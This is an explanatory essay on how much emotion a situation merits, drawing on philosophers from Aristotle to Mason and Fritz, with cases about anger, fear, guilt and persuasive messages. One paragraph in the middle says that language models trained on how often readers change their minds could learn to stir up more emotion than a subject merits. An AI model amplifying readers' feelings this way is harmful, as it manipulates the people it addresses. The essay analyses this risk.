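# How much emotion a situation merits: proportionate intensity in persuasion by people and by language models

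## The right emotion in the wrong amount

An emotion has proportionate intensity when it is as strong as the situation merits. People often judge this in others, as when they tell a friend that it was only a parking ticket, or remark that a neighbour took the news of a death strangely well. They usually accept that some irritation or grief is in order, and object to the amount. Philosophers have written about these judgments since Aristotle. Such judgments bear on persuasion because speakers, advertisers and now AI systems can change how strongly people feel about something as well as what they feel.

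At the end of a project, a colleague thanks the team by name but leaves out Dana, who did a modest share of the work. The omission was careless and slightly disrespectful. Dana might feel nothing, or she might be annoyed for the rest of the morning. She might also be so furious that she cannot work, goes over the insult for days and wants the colleague fired.

An emotion can be wrong in kind or in amount. Annoyance and fury are both forms of anger, which is the right kind of emotion to have about a slight, but fury is far too strong for this one. If being left out had made Dana proud or afraid, the emotion would have been the wrong kind, and no amount of it would have suited the occasion.

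The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson drew this distinction in "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), an article on what people mean when they call an emotion appropriate. They call the two respects "shape" and "size". Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, illustrates them with a spider and a lollipop. Fear of a spider has the wrong shape if the person can see that the spider is harmless. A little pleasure at finding a lollipop would be fine, but manic glee has the wrong size unless the lollipop has some special significance.

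Dana's indifference is harder to classify, since she has no emotion that could be too small. Fritz argues that feeling nothing can still be an emotional mistake, using the example of a man who hears on the news that a hurricane is about to destroy his home town and probably kill many of his friends and family. If he listens closely and feels only a twinge of fear, he has underreacted. If he feels no fear, he has gone further in the same direction, and it would be odd if going from a twinge to nothing made his reaction right. Fritz compares this to a rule for degrees of belief that nobody would accept. Under that rule, someone who ought to be about 80 per cent confident of a claim becomes more and more irrational as her confidence falls, but is rational again when it reaches zero.

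A defender of the indifferent can reply that someone who has never considered a thing is not apathetic about it. Fritz accepts this but thinks it excuses little, because people fail to respond even to things they are attending to. A driver listening to the radio may take in an unjust policy, a dead animal on the road and unusually lovely weather within a few seconds, and will hardly feel indignation, disgust and delight in turn. Fritz thinks most people's emotional lives are full of such shortfalls, often blameless ones. This conclusion is severe, but it implies that a speaker who makes an audience feel more has not necessarily exaggerated anything, since the audience may have been feeling too little. If the slight merits a little anger, Dana's indifference falls only a little short of what is merited, while her fury greatly exceeds it.

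In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BCE, Aristotle observed that people can feel fear, confidence, anger and pity "both too much and too little, and in both cases not well". He wrote that we stand badly with regard to anger if we feel it violently or too weakly. He called the right amount the intermediate, which need not be the halfway point. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, it does not follow that a trainer should order six. A proportionate emotion can also be intense. The hurricane merits intense fear, and moderate concern would be too weak a response. In "Emotion and Sentiment" (1954), the English philosopher C. D. Broad distinguished two ways an emotion can fit its object, in its quality and in its degree of intensity.

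An emotion can be the wrong kind or the wrong size, but it can also last too long or be felt by the wrong person. In *The Subtleties of Fit*, Achs and Na'aman describe a woman who is so surprised to find a colleague wearing exactly the same outfit at work that she falls off her seat and needs several minutes to recover. Her surprise is too intense. They also describe someone still laughing heartily at a lunchtime quip a month later, and someone bursting with pride at a stranger's award. The quip was amusing, but the laughter has gone on too long, and the award was something to be proud of, but not for a stranger.

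### Fit, usefulness and moral goodness

Philosophers say that an emotion fits when its object merits it, as danger merits fear and loss merits grief. Mason adds in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* that the emotion's strength must also be proportional to how shameful, admirable or frightening the object is. A man who strongly admires someone only slightly admirable is right to admire them, but he admires them too much.

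Philosophers disagree about what kind of relation fit is. D'Arms and Jacobson liken it to truth: a belief is true when the world is as the believer takes it to be, and fear fits when the thing feared really is fearsome. Naar, in *The Fittingness of Emotions*, thinks this comparison misses something. To call a person worthy of admiration is to say that certain considerations, such as her achievements, count in favour of admiring her. In the same way, evidence counts in favour of believing a claim, but the claim's truth alone does not. The disagreement matters for theories of emotion but makes little difference to Dana's case, because on either account one settles whether her anger fits by looking at what the colleague did.

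How useful anger would be doesn't determine how much of it a situation merits. Mason borrows a stock example in which an evil demon threatens to torture you unless you admire something that is not admirable. Admiring it would be in your interest, but that would not make it any more admirable. D'Arms gave a more everyday example when Scarantino (2016) interviewed him in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*. Someone laughs sincerely at the boss's joke at a party and realises afterwards that the joke was weak. It was good to have laughed, because it pleased the boss, but the person was more amused than the joke deserved. Similarly, the amount of anger the omission merits doesn't depend on whether Dana's fury might frighten her colleagues into never overlooking her again, or whether even mild annoyance might lose her a promotion.

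There can also be moral reasons to feel less of an emotion than is fitting. In a standard example, a recently widowed parent may have lost so much that overwhelming grief would fit, but feeling all of it might harm the children, so it may be morally better for the parent to feel less. Concluding that the death was therefore a smaller loss would be an instance of what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy, which is inferring that an emotion is unfitting from the claim that it would be wrong or vicious to feel it. D'Arms explained to Scarantino that it may be better to turn the other cheek than to be angry, even when you have suffered a wrong that makes anger fitting.

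The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose a campaigner reasons that the public ought to be enraged about some abuse because rage would get a law passed. That is a reason to want the rage, but it does not show that the abuse is bad enough to merit it.

Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, agrees with D'Arms and Jacobson that the wrongness of feeling an emotion cannot be what makes it inaccurate, but objects that they find the fallacy in philosophers who never committed it, especially followers of Aristotle. These philosophers hold that feeling an emotion accurately is itself a moral achievement, because people cannot learn to feel in the right ways without caring about the right things. So if Dana is furious because she cares far too much about getting her due, "you are being vain" and "it wasn't that bad" may be closer to one criticism than two. D'Arms and Jacobson offer a counterexample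 to the general idea that virtue sets the standard for accurate emotion. They argue that in a desperate battle that must not be lost, fear would not help anyone act well and a brave warrior feels none, even though the situation is as fearsome as any could be.

Yao seems right that some moral faults, such as vanity, distort a person's view of how much has happened. This point does not help the campaigner, because he argues from the good consequences of rage, and Yao finds D'Arms and Jacobson's argument against that type of inference compelling.

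In a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, Olson (2023) complains that it is still obscure what fittingness is and how anyone could reach justified conclusions about what fits. The complaint is especially strong about how much emotion is fitting. Most people would agree that leaving a colleague out of the thanks merits some anger and no pride. It is much less clear how they would show that it merits an hour of annoyance rather than a day, or whether there is a single right amount.

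### Displayed, aroused and fitting intensity

When people call a message "too emotional", they may mean any of three quantities. Displayed intensity is the strength of the emotion expressed in a text, voice or image. Aroused intensity is the strength of the emotion the message produces in its audience. Fitting intensity is the strength, or range of strengths, that the subject of the message merits.

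How much emotion a message displays does not determine whether the emotion it produces is proportionate. Suppose a neighbour hammers on doors at three in the morning, screaming that the building is on fire, and it is. The display is intense, and the residents who run out in terror are reacting proportionately. Suppose instead that a clinic writes to a patient, in flat administrative prose, that a scan has found a small spot, that such spots are almost always harmless, and that she should book a routine check within six months. She lies awake for a week, convinced that she is dying. The letter displays almost no emotion, but her fear is far greater than the spot merits or the clinic's information supports.

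The same screaming about the fire could also have produced too little fear. Residents who had sat through a dozen false alarms might have gone back to sleep. Counting angry words or exclamation marks in a text therefore measures only displayed intensity. Asking readers how they felt comes closer to measuring aroused intensity. Neither method shows whether the feeling was excessive, because judging that requires knowing something about the fire or the spot.

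The distinction also clarifies what it means to accuse a speaker of whipping up or playing down emotion. Amplification raises people's emotion above the fitting intensity, and deflation lowers it below that. The screaming neighbour did neither, but a landlord who stood calmly in the burning hallway and told everyone there was no hurry would have deflated their fear.

### Fit to the facts and fit to the evidence

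People respond to a situation as they understand it, and they can be misinformed through no fault of their own. Fritz describes someone who feels jealous after hearing that his best friend now prefers a new friend. The report is false, so the jealousy never fitted the facts. Still, there was something apt about it while he had good reason to believe the report, and that would be missing if he stayed jealous after learning the truth. Philosophers call this the difference between objective and subjective fit, or between fit and warrant. According to Achs and Na'aman, a person's attitude is subjectively fitting if she is justified, given her evidence, in taking it to be objectively fitting. Subjective fit could more plainly be called evidence-relative fit.

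An emotion can also fit the facts without being justified by the evidence. Naar quotes a case from the philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni in which a man called Bernard is elated that his wife is in good health. She is, but he believes it on the word of an unreliable informant, so his evidence doesn't justify his elation.

Both standards apply to how strong an emotion is. Suppose an acquaintance whom Dana has every reason to trust tells her, falsely, that the colleague told the manager she did nothing on the project and then left her out on purpose. Strong anger is now a reasonable response to what Dana believes, but it is much too strong for what happened, which was a careless omission. The acquaintance has made her angrier without making her unreasonable, and he may have done it in a calm tone. He could instead have told the truth and worked on her feelings directly, for example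 by harping on the insult until she was angrier than her understanding of the event could support. Someone who checked Dana's anger only against what she had been told would notice the second tactic but miss the first.

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make proportion a pressing question because they can set the emotional strength of a message at will. A model can describe the omission in the meeting as an oversight, a snub or an act of contempt, in as many versions as the user asks for, and tailor each to a different reader. A human speaker can do some of this, but slowly, and usually within the limits of a temperament. The model directly controls displayed intensity. Aroused intensity also depends on the reader, and the wording does not change how much anger the omission merits. If a developer trains a model on how often readers change their minds,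 the resulting score does not distinguish readers moved by proportionate anger from those moved by excessive anger, so the training would reward excess wherever it persuades better. How often excess persuades better, and whether models have learned to exploit it, are empirical questions.

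## Which parts of an emotion have to be proportionate

Dana might think that leaving her out of the thanks was a minor discourtesy and still be unable to think about anything else all week. Her anger is too strong if its strength includes how much it takes over her week, but not if its strength is only a matter of how bad she thinks the slight was.

Mason holds that an emotion is fitting only if its strength is proportional to how much its object merits it. "Strength" here is a placeholder for whichever aspects of an emotion bear on whether it is proportionate, and the condition doesn't specify which aspects those are.

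An emotion usually has several parts, and several of them could be what has to be proportionate. Someone who is afraid of a dog has noticed it and thinks it is dangerous. Her heart speeds up, her face changes, she feels dread, she cannot look away and she wants to leave. These parts can vary separately to some extent. A person who walks calmly past the dog may think it more dangerous than a person who crosses the road shaking. Anyone who calls a fear too strong therefore needs to say which part is too strong.

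### Overreaction as overestimation

Many philosophers hold that an emotion fits when it represents its object accurately. On this view, fear represents a thing as dangerous to some degree, so it is too strong if it represents more danger than there is and too weak if it represents less. The view is attractive partly because it explains fit, which many people find obscure, in terms of accuracy, which they understand better. It also suits several theories of emotion, since the representation could be a judgment or something closer to a perception. And it would make proportion fairly easy to check in principle, since we could compare how dangerous a dog is with how dangerous our fear represents it as being.

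Mason tests the accurate-representation view with invented cases. Tony's fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but he can attend to nothing else and has an overwhelming urge to get away. Beatrice's guilt correctly represents her offence as grave, but she feels hardly any pull to make amends. Both emotions are accurate, so on this view both fit, yet Tony seems to be overreacting and Beatrice underreacting. The way people ordinarily criticise emotions supports this judgement. Suppose Sophie commits a small faux pas, keeps going over it and announces that she can never show her face there again. A friend who replies that it wasn't that embarrassing is objecting, at least in part, to the brooding and the plan to stay away.

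A defender can answer that an emotion is just a representation and everything else is an effect of it. Tony's fear would then fit the danger, and only the fixation and urge it causes would be excessive. Mason finds it more plausible that attention and motivation are parts of emotions, even if an emotion can occur without them. Fear of an angry bear is usually more intense than fear of a hissing goose, and some of the extra intensity seems to consist of a sharper pang, a more agitated body and a stronger urge to escape. The dispute is partly about what the word "emotion" covers. Both sides can agree that something in Tony's reaction is out of proportion to a mild danger, and that checking his estimate of the danger would not reveal it.

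Naar has a different objection to the accurate-representation view, which applies even when the estimate is wrong. Someone who wants a saucer of mud has presumably misjudged what the mud is worth. But he could have misjudged it without wanting it, so wanting it is a further mistake. Likewise, a person who fears a harmless dog misjudges the dog and also responds in a way that nothing about the dog supports. If Naar is right, even an ordinary overreaction involves a mistake beyond overestimating the object.

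### Resentment that cools

D'Arms has suggested a subtler defence, drawing on his work with Jacobson. In their theory, the whole syndrome of feelings, attention and motivation appraises the object, rather than any single component of the emotion. How dangerous a fear represents something as being therefore depends partly on how strongly it holds the person's attention and motivates her to escape. Tony's case, as Mason describes it, is then impossible. A fear that overwhelms Tony represents its object as very dangerous, whatever he would say about the danger if asked, so it is inaccurate after all. D'Arms offers this defence on behalf of others and rejects the accurate-representation view himself, for a reason much like Naar's.

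Mason replies with a case about memory. Someone resents a minor offence just after it happens, and ten years later she remembers it and feels a little resentment again. The later resentment probably holds her attention less and motivates her less, but the offence may still seem just as serious to her as it did then. If so, attention and motivation can weaken while the appraisal stays the same, so the appraisal must be a separate component.

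In *True Blame*, Clarke and Rawling reach a similar conclusion through a longer argument about resentment, indignation and guilt. They dispute the claim that these blaming emotions are fitting exactly when the thoughts they contain are true. Defenders of the claim disagree about which thoughts those are. Peter Graham proposes that blame represents someone as having violated a moral requirement of respect. Douglas Portmore adds that it represents the wrongdoer as deserving some further amount of guilt, regret and remorse, and that this amount determines how intense the blame is.

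Clarke and Rawling begin with people who blame differently despite holding the same views. Al wakes two neighbours early on a Saturday by clearing his driveway with a leaf blower. Sue marches over and tells him off, while Tim is merely annoyed and decides not to invite Al to a poker game. Sue and Tim may agree entirely about how inconsiderate Al was and what he deserves, and differ only in temperament. Similarly, you might blame a friend who deceived you more heatedly than a foreign prince who had a journalist murdered years ago, without thinking that the friend did something worse.

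Clarke and Rawling admit that these examples are not enough, because the heat of blame may not be the same as its severity. You might blame the prince more severely but the friend more hotly. So they turn to a case from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch. A ten-year-old called Megan lets her ball roll into a flowerbed. It does no damage, but her neighbour, Mr Anderson, berates her until she leaves in tears. She resents him intensely. At forty, she still resents him, but only very slightly. She now seems to blame him less severely than she used to, yet she need not think that the outburst was less serious, that Anderson bore her less ill will, or that he deserves to feel any less guilty.

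This is a problem for the view that an emotion fits exactly when the thoughts in it are true. Megan might instead have held a grudge and resented Anderson at forty as fiercely as ever, with the same thoughts about him. If those thoughts are true, the view implies that the fierce resentment and the faint one both fit, which is wrong about one of them whether or not blame ought to fade.

The obvious remedy is to find another thought that changes whenever the size of the blame changes. Gideon Rosen suggests that resentment contains a desire for some payback and the thought that the wrongdoer deserves it. But this adds only what the resentful person wants, and Megan may want the same payback less strongly. Another candidate is the thought that the incident matters less in her life now. Clarke and Rawling doubt that this thought is part of the blame. They also argue that if an offence's importance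 is just how much the person cares about it, someone who cares enormously about a trivial slight can resent it enormously and still be accurate. If the importance is objective, people are rarely in a position to judge it. Objective importance also seems to set the wrong size for blame, since severe blame of the prince can fit even if the murder has little bearing on one's own life.

As a last resort, one could say that every blaming emotion includes the thought that the emotion is fitting at its current strength. That would rule out disproportionate blame, but only by using the notion of fit that the account was supposed to explain. Clarke and Rawling do not claim to have shown that no other thought could work.

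Their argument is strong against philosophers who list particular thoughts, but weaker against D'Arms and Jacobson, who can say that Megan's faint resentment presents the outburst as minor even though she believes it was serious. A person's emotion and her beliefs can conflict, as when someone who knows that flying is safe is terrified on the plane. Mason answers that the later resentment need not make the offence seem any smaller to the person who feels it, and that how an emotion seems to that person is evidence of what it represents. But this evidence comes from introspection, and Olson notes that D'Arms and Jacobson doubt that people introspect reliably about the motives in their own anger. They could have similar doubts here.

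Which theory is right matters less for judging proportion than one might expect, because both count attention and motivation. D'Arms and Jacobson think these help to constitute the appraisal, while Mason counts them in addition to it. On either theory, someone who looked only at what Tony says about the danger would miss his overreaction.

### Reasons to be moved

If motivation matters so much, it may be the only part of an emotion that has to be proportionate. Mason develops this possibility from what the psychologist Nico Frijda called control precedence, the tendency of an emotional urge to take priority over whatever else a person is doing. The urge readies the body, as when fear raises the heart rate and sends blood to the large muscles. It also steers attention, so someone who feels guilty keeps thinking about what she did and how she might apologise or compensate for it. And it interrupts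 other activities. A woman absorbed in a book stops reading when a large dog bounds towards her, and she will not easily resume while the dog is there. All these effects serve the emotion's goal, which is safety for fear and making amends for guilt.

On the reasons-for-motivation view, an emotion fits when the balance of reasons supports having the motivation that comes with it. The only reasons that count are those that also bear on whether the object merits the emotion. A dog's size and temper count because they are reasons to be motivated to get away from it and also help make it fearsome. The threat from the demon who demands admiration does not count, because it does not help make anything admirable.

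On this view, the balance of reasons for and against an emotion determines how much of it fits. Suppose someone breaks an important promise in order to do a small amount of good. The broken promise is a reason to feel guilty and want to make amends, and the good is a reason against. If the promise outweighs the good, some guilt fits, and how much depends on how far the promise outweighs the good. The guilt can then be too strong or too weak in several respects. The person may feel too driven to make amends, or want to make amends that are far too large or too small. The guilt may also take up too much of her attention or interrupt the rest of her life too often. This account is more informative than an instruction to match guilt to the offence, although there is no common scale for measuring the promise against the good.

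Mason nevertheless thinks the view fails, and the objection is the reverse of the one about Tony. Daniel resents James for lying to him. His resentment moves and occupies him exactly as much as the lie merits, but it represents the lie as much worse than it was. Peter feels guilty about betraying Sonia and has a suitably strong urge to put things right, but his guilt represents the betrayal as less serious than it was. Nothing is wrong with how these men are moved, but Mason thinks both emotions are disproportionate as wholes.

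Daniel's case is less immediately convincing than Tony's, because Daniel is exactly as resentful in practice as he should be, and one could say that he is only mistaken, not overreacting. But his picture of the lie is part of how he resents James, and a friend could sensibly tell him that it wasn't that bad. It seems arbitrary to let this remark apply to Sophie's brooding but not to Daniel's exaggerated picture.

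A further difficulty is that some emotions don't move anyone to act. A reader can fittingly admire someone who died centuries ago, or be indignant about a cruel character in a novel, without being moved to do anything. A defender might ask how the reader would be moved if the character were real. Mason objects that this assesses a different emotion from the one the reader has, and that making the character real could change what fits, since violence that is funny in a story may not be funny in life. Some emotions may also have no goal. D'Arms and Jacobson favour a motivational theory of many emotions, but Olson reports that they concede it is hard to identify goals for joy and sorrow.

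Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, avoids part of this difficulty by separating what an emotion directs a person to do from whether it motivates her to do it. Someone who reads about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti may be angry without being motivated to act, because there is nothing left to do. Kauppinen thinks her anger still directs her to act against the enslavers. For him, an emotion fits when features of its object give her a reason to do what the emotion directs, and that reason is strong enough to be decisive unless something weighty counts against it. This account works well for emotions about people who are dead or far away. But Kauppinen sets aside the question of an emotion's size, so his account explains why anger about slavery is fitting but not how much anger is fitting.

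### Both at once

Mason's own account combines the two requirements. An emotion fits when it represents its object accurately and the balance of relevant reasons supports its motivational part, which includes its grip on attention and its tendency to interrupt as well as the urge itself. On this account, Tony and Beatrice fail the motivational requirement, while Daniel and Peter fail because they see the offence inaccurately. Errors on one requirement do not cancel out errors on the other. If Dana took the careless omission for deliberate contempt but felt hardly any urge to respond, her anger would fail both requirements.

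Mason adds a clause for emotions that do not motivate the person who feels them. If the lack of motivation is a defect, as when someone could make amends for a real offence but feels no pull to do so, the emotion does not fit. Otherwise, as with indignation at a fictional character, whether the emotion fits depends only on its accuracy. The clause relies on people being able to recognise a defect, which is easy in these two examples. It is harder to say how much a famine on another continent should move a newspaper reader who could send money but do little else.

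The hybrid view also has to account for feeling, which most people would mention first if asked how strong an emotion was. Guilt, for example, ought to hurt. Mason agrees but doubts that feeling needs a third requirement, because most of how an emotion feels comes from the parts already counted. Much of the feeling of fear is the body getting ready to run, and the pain of guilt may partly be the frustration of wanting to make amends and not yet having done so.

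Of the accounts so far, the hybrid fits the cases best, mostly because it counts everything the other accounts leave out as a mistake. But it requires an emotion to match its object in several respects, and it does not explain how to combine these into one judgment of strength when the emotion is slightly too high in some and slightly too low in others.

### Whether a racing heart can be out of proportion

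Mason leaves open whether bodily changes themselves can be more or less than a situation merits. Most philosophers would say they cannot. They distinguish beliefs, intentions and emotions, which a person can hold for good or bad reasons, from headaches, hunger and heart rates, which merely have causes. Na'aman, in *What Is Evaluable for Fit?*, thinks they draw this distinction in the wrong place.

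He compares your heart racing after a run to catch a bus with your heart racing at the same rate when you are camping alone and wake to find a bear standing over you. It makes no sense to ask whether your heart rate after the run is justified, but with the bear it seems to be a response to the danger, just as the fear is. If the bear turned out to be a friend in a convincing costume, we would expect your heart to slow down once you realised, and if it kept pounding we might try to persuade you that there was nothing to worry about. If a mouse had caused the same pounding, we would think both the fear and the heart rate unjustified.

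Na'aman supports this with the example of a speaker whose heart is racing before a talk. He is afraid that the audience will expose him as a fraud. One friend reminds him that earlier audiences liked the talk, and another offers him a tranquillizer. Either friend might slow his heart, but the first would do so by changing the reasons he takes himself to have, whereas the second would ignore those reasons. Na'aman infers that the speaker's heart is racing for a reason, since otherwise there would be no reason to ignore.

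The philosopher Angela Smith, by contrast, has argued that people's judgments only cause such bodily states. She thinks it makes sense to ask someone to justify her fear of public speaking, but not the nausea that comes with it, because nausea is not about anything. Na'aman replies that nausea sometimes is about something. A man who says he is sick to his stomach over what he did may mean it literally, and if he has done nothing wrong, a friend may reasonably ask what justifies the reaction. The fact that bad shellfish can also cause nausea doesn't show that this man's nausea is about nothing.

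According to Na'aman, a bodily change can be fitting or unfitting only if it is explained by the person's understanding of what is happening, which he calls a narrative. A driver stuck in traffic sees someone in another car scratch his chin, takes it for an insult and becomes furious. His racing heart is part of his anger because his narrative about the insult explains it, and it is unfitting because the narrative is false. If a pill had already sped up your heart before the bear appeared, your heart rate would be neither fitting nor unfitting, even if you were also afraid.

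Na'aman makes a good case that a racing heart can be a response to something, and so can be misplaced. He does not say how fast a heart should beat at the sight of a bear, and it is hard to imagine what would settle that. Heart rate is the same in the bus and bear examples, but only one of them involves fear, so someone who doesn't know the story can learn little from the rate alone.

### Checking a message

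These accounts differ in which features of a persuasive message matter. Suppose a company that sells burglar alarms sends a leaflet to everyone on a quiet street. The leaflet reports, correctly, that burglars broke into two garden sheds there last year but no houses. On the accurate-representation view, we should check what the leaflet leads readers to believe about the danger, including anything it only implies. The leaflet passes if readers conclude that there is a small risk to sheds.

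Suppose the company also sends an alert to each resident's phone every evening, with the sound of breaking glass and a clock counting down to the end of a discount. The alerts may not change the residents' estimate of the risk, but they interrupt dinner and keep burglary on residents' minds, and the clock adds urgency unrelated to the burglars. Residents who respond as intended will be in Tony's position. To notice this, one has to ask how much attention the alerts take up, how hard they push people to act, and whether two broken sheds justify that much attention or pressure.

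A different leaflet might falsely claim that an armed gang is going from house to house, but suggest only that residents lock the back door at night. That is sensible even on a quiet street, so someone who assessed only what the leaflet moves people to do would find nothing to object to. But residents who believe the claim may end up like Daniel, with roughly the right motivation and a badly exaggerated picture of the danger. On the hybrid account, an assessor would have to check each leaflet's claims, how strongly it holds attention and how strongly it pushes people to act. These checks would show only what sort of emotion each leaflet invites, not how residents feel, because people will react differently to the same leaflet.

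## Whether there is one right amount of emotion

We can know which parts of Dana's anger have to be proportionate without knowing how much anger the omission merits. It might merit exactly one strength of anger, or any strength between a lower and an upper limit. Or the requirement might be purely comparative, so that a worse offence merits more anger than a lesser one but neither merits any particular amount. Mason's condition that an emotion's strength be proportional to what its object merits is compatible with all three answers.

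### Three offences and two people

Suppose Ruth and Marcus work with the same man, who wrongs each of them in the same three ways over a year. He leaves them out of the thanks at a meeting, presents their analysis to a client as his own, and finally lies to their manager that they falsified their expenses. Ruth and Marcus agree that the lie was the most serious offence and the omission the least, but Marcus is twice as angry as Ruth each time. The table gives invented numbers for their anger, on a scale where 100 is the most anger a person can feel, along with possible fitting amounts.

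| Offence | Ruth's anger | Marcus's anger | Fitting anger, if a single point | Fitting anger, if a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the thanks | 6 | 12 | 9 | 4 to 14 |
| Takes credit for their analysis | 20 | 40 | 30 | 16 to 45 |
| Falsely reports them | 40 | 80 | 60 | 50 to 90 |

If a single strength of emotion fits each offence, Ruth underreacts every time and Marcus overreacts every time. With a different fitting strength, one of them could be right about an offence, but never both, since they never feel the same amount. If a range fits, both respond fittingly to the omission and the stolen analysis, and Marcus also responds fittingly to the false report, but Ruth is too calm about it. If only ranking matters, neither makes a mistake.

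The ranking answer is too lenient. A colleague whose anger stood at 97, 98 and 99 would also have the offences in the right order, although he would be furious about the thanks. A stricter version would compare ratios as well. Pettigrove (2022), in *What Virtue Adds to Value*, quotes such a rule from the philosopher Thomas Hurka: if one thing is n times as good as another, we should love it exactly n times as intensely. The colleague would break a similar rule for anger, but someone who felt a hundredth of Ruth's anger at each offence would satisfy it, despite barely noticing a false accusation. People also criticise single reactions without comparing them with others. The friend who told Sophie that her faux pas wasn't that embarrassing did not need to know how Sophie reacts to anything else.

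A defender of ranges may still need a separate ranking requirement, that people be angrier about the worse offence. If the ranges for the omission and the stolen analysis overlapped, someone could be angrier about the omission than about the stolen analysis, which is worse, while staying within both ranges. The defender would presumably want to count that as a mistake.

### A point or a range

Fritz, in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like*, argues against the single-point view. If your admiration for an athlete is fitting, very slightly stronger admiration would presumably be fitting too. Barry Maguire, whom Achs and Na'aman quote, gives a more everyday example. When rush-hour traffic in Los Angeles is light, it is fitting to feel "more than mildly pleased but less than ecstatic". It is hard to believe that light traffic merits one exact degree of pleasure within that range.

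A defender of a single right degree of emotion could say that it exists but we can't detect it, and would then have to explain what determines it. Fritz looks for help in a debate about belief, where some philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence in a claim. They argue that if several degrees were rational, settling on one would be arbitrary. Ginger Schultheis adds that people are unsure where such a range would end, so a degree of confidence near the edge is more likely to be irrational than one in the middle. Schultheis concludes that it is irrational to take that risk when a safer option is available.

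Fritz doubts that either argument carries over to emotions, and compares choosing an emotion's strength to choosing curtains. Suppose any blue from baby blue to deep blue would match a room. Baby blue is a riskier choice because you might be wrong about where the matching colours end, but if it does match, it matches as well as the safer blues.

The comparison answers the worry about risk, but it assumes that everything within the range fits equally well. Maguire denies that fit comes in degrees, while Selim Berker thinks it does. If Berker is right, one could insist that only the best strength is strictly fitting, just as only a jar with nothing in it is strictly empty, and that the rest of the range consists of near misses that people tolerate. This view would change little in practice, since its holders could tolerate the same reactions that a defender of ranges calls fitting.

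Achs and Na'aman also support variation with a case in which an American and an Englishman with identical tastes eat the same meal, and each thinks it the best he has ever had. Achs and Na'aman find it plausible that more delight is fitting for the American because of differences between the two cultures. This is weaker evidence for a range than the traffic example, because there could still be exactly one fitting amount of delight for each man. The difference may also lie partly in how much delight each man shows, since Achs and Na'aman count expression as part of an emotion's size.

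The range of fitting intensities can include zero. Fritz's hurricane example showed that feeling nothing is a mistake wherever a faint emotion would be too faint, but sometimes even the faintest emotion would be strong enough. Suppose a careless banking error costs you five dollars and merits the smallest regret you are capable of feeling. Suppose instead that you were half as careless and lost only $2.50. On the single-point view, only one response fits, either that same tiny regret or indifference. Fritz finds it more natural to say that both fit, regret because you carelessly lost some money and indifference because the loss is no big deal.

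One could object that a tiny regret gets both things right, since its size reflects how small the loss was, and so must fit better than indifference. Fritz replies that leaving something out is different from getting it wrong. The bottom half of a photograph shows less than the whole but is no less accurate. This seems right about the bank fee, though it doesn't explain why indifference to the hurricane is worse than incomplete. The cases differ because the range for the hurricane starts well above zero.

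If the range of fitting anger at being left out of the thanks includes zero, Dana's indifference is fitting. Someone who then talked her into mild annoyance would have moved her from one fitting response to another, without amplifying her anger or correcting an underreaction.

### No common scale

The table puts the anger an offence merits and the anger a person feels on one scale, but nobody knows how to do this outside an invented example. The seriousness of a false report is not measured in units of anger. Achs and Na'aman doubt that we can compare the size of a value with the size of a response without circular reasoning. We could define "merits 60" to mean that 60 units of anger would fit the offence, but then the advice to match our anger to the offence would be uninformative.

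The ranking view has an advantage here because we can compare the order of the offences with the order of someone's feelings without a common unit. The ratio version loses much of this advantage. Pinsent, commenting on Pettigrove's paper, points out that proportion involves relations among values themselves, as well as between values and attitudes. To apply the ratio version to Ruth and Marcus, we would have to establish that a false report is, say, exactly twice as bad as a stolen analysis, and it is unclear how anyone could.

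There is also a limit to how strongly people can feel. Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, observes that ten thousand deaths are far worse than ten, but nobody feels a thousand times worse on hearing of them. Someone who already feels terrible about ten deaths can't feel much worse about ten thousand. Moller thinks it would be silly to look for a reason why each further death should matter less. If he is right, no one could follow the ratio rule across large disasters, and most people underreact to them however a speaker describes them.

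People can find the rough limits of a range without a formula by thinking about clear cases. A week of sleepless fury over the thanks is too much, and a shrug at a false report that could end a career is too little. People may disagree about the many cases in between.

### Who feels it, and when

Ruth and Marcus might also have different ranges. Suppose Marcus's visa depends on his job, so the false report could force him to leave the country. He has more to be angry about than Ruth, and his anger could fit even if the same anger would be excessive in her. Achs and Na'aman give simpler examples. Someone with a severe peanut allergy can fittingly fear peanuts, though peanuts are not fearsome in general. When one research team beats another to a cure, the losing team's failure is disappointing, but it would be odd for the winners to be disappointed by it.

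Achs and Na'aman also think a person's own conduct can matter. If the manager has often taken credit for other people's work without feeling bad about it, they would say her blame of the man who did it to Ruth doesn't fit. Other philosophers say her blame would fit but would be morally objectionable because she is a hypocrite. Either way, how good or bad something is does not alone determine how strongly a given person should feel about it.

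Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, makes fit depend even more on the individual. He thinks that people express their cares, concerns and commitments through their emotions, and that we can't determine whether an emotion fits without considering everything that person values. Fritz likewise leaves open the possibility that two people with different emotional sensibilities could fittingly react to the same situation in wildly different ways.

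Clarke and Rawling's worry about resentment applies here too. If caring more always made stronger emotion fitting, a vain man who cares enormously about being thanked would be right to be furious when he isn't. Caring too much about a trifle cannot be enough to make fury fit, but how much people care has to count to some extent, along with circumstances such as the visa or the allergy. A woman whose old dog dies should surely feel more than a neighbour who never liked it, mainly because she loved the dog. I know of no precise way to draw this line, and anyone who judges a stranger's reaction without knowing the person's circumstances and attachments will often get it wrong.

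The fitting amount of emotion may also change over time for one person. Moller describes a common pattern in which an emotion spikes and then resets. Someone whose spouse dies grieves intensely and is often back to normal within months, although the loss is as great as it ever was. Sometimes an emotion fades simply because the person stops caring. Moller was devastated in sixth grade when a friend left him out of a birthday party, and he no longer cares. It is harder to explain why emotion fades when people still care about what they lost.

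Na'aman argues that some emotions use up the reasons for them, so that having grieved for a long time can make it fitting to grieve less. Berislav Marušić similarly holds that reasons for grief expire. Moller thinks instead that the later calm does not fit. Emotions have to reset to work, because someone who stayed as angry as possible with a parent from the age of ten could not register anything the parent did afterwards. This explains why grief and anger fade, but it does not show that the loss or the offence merits less of them. People may still have excellent practical reasons to be glad that these emotions fade.

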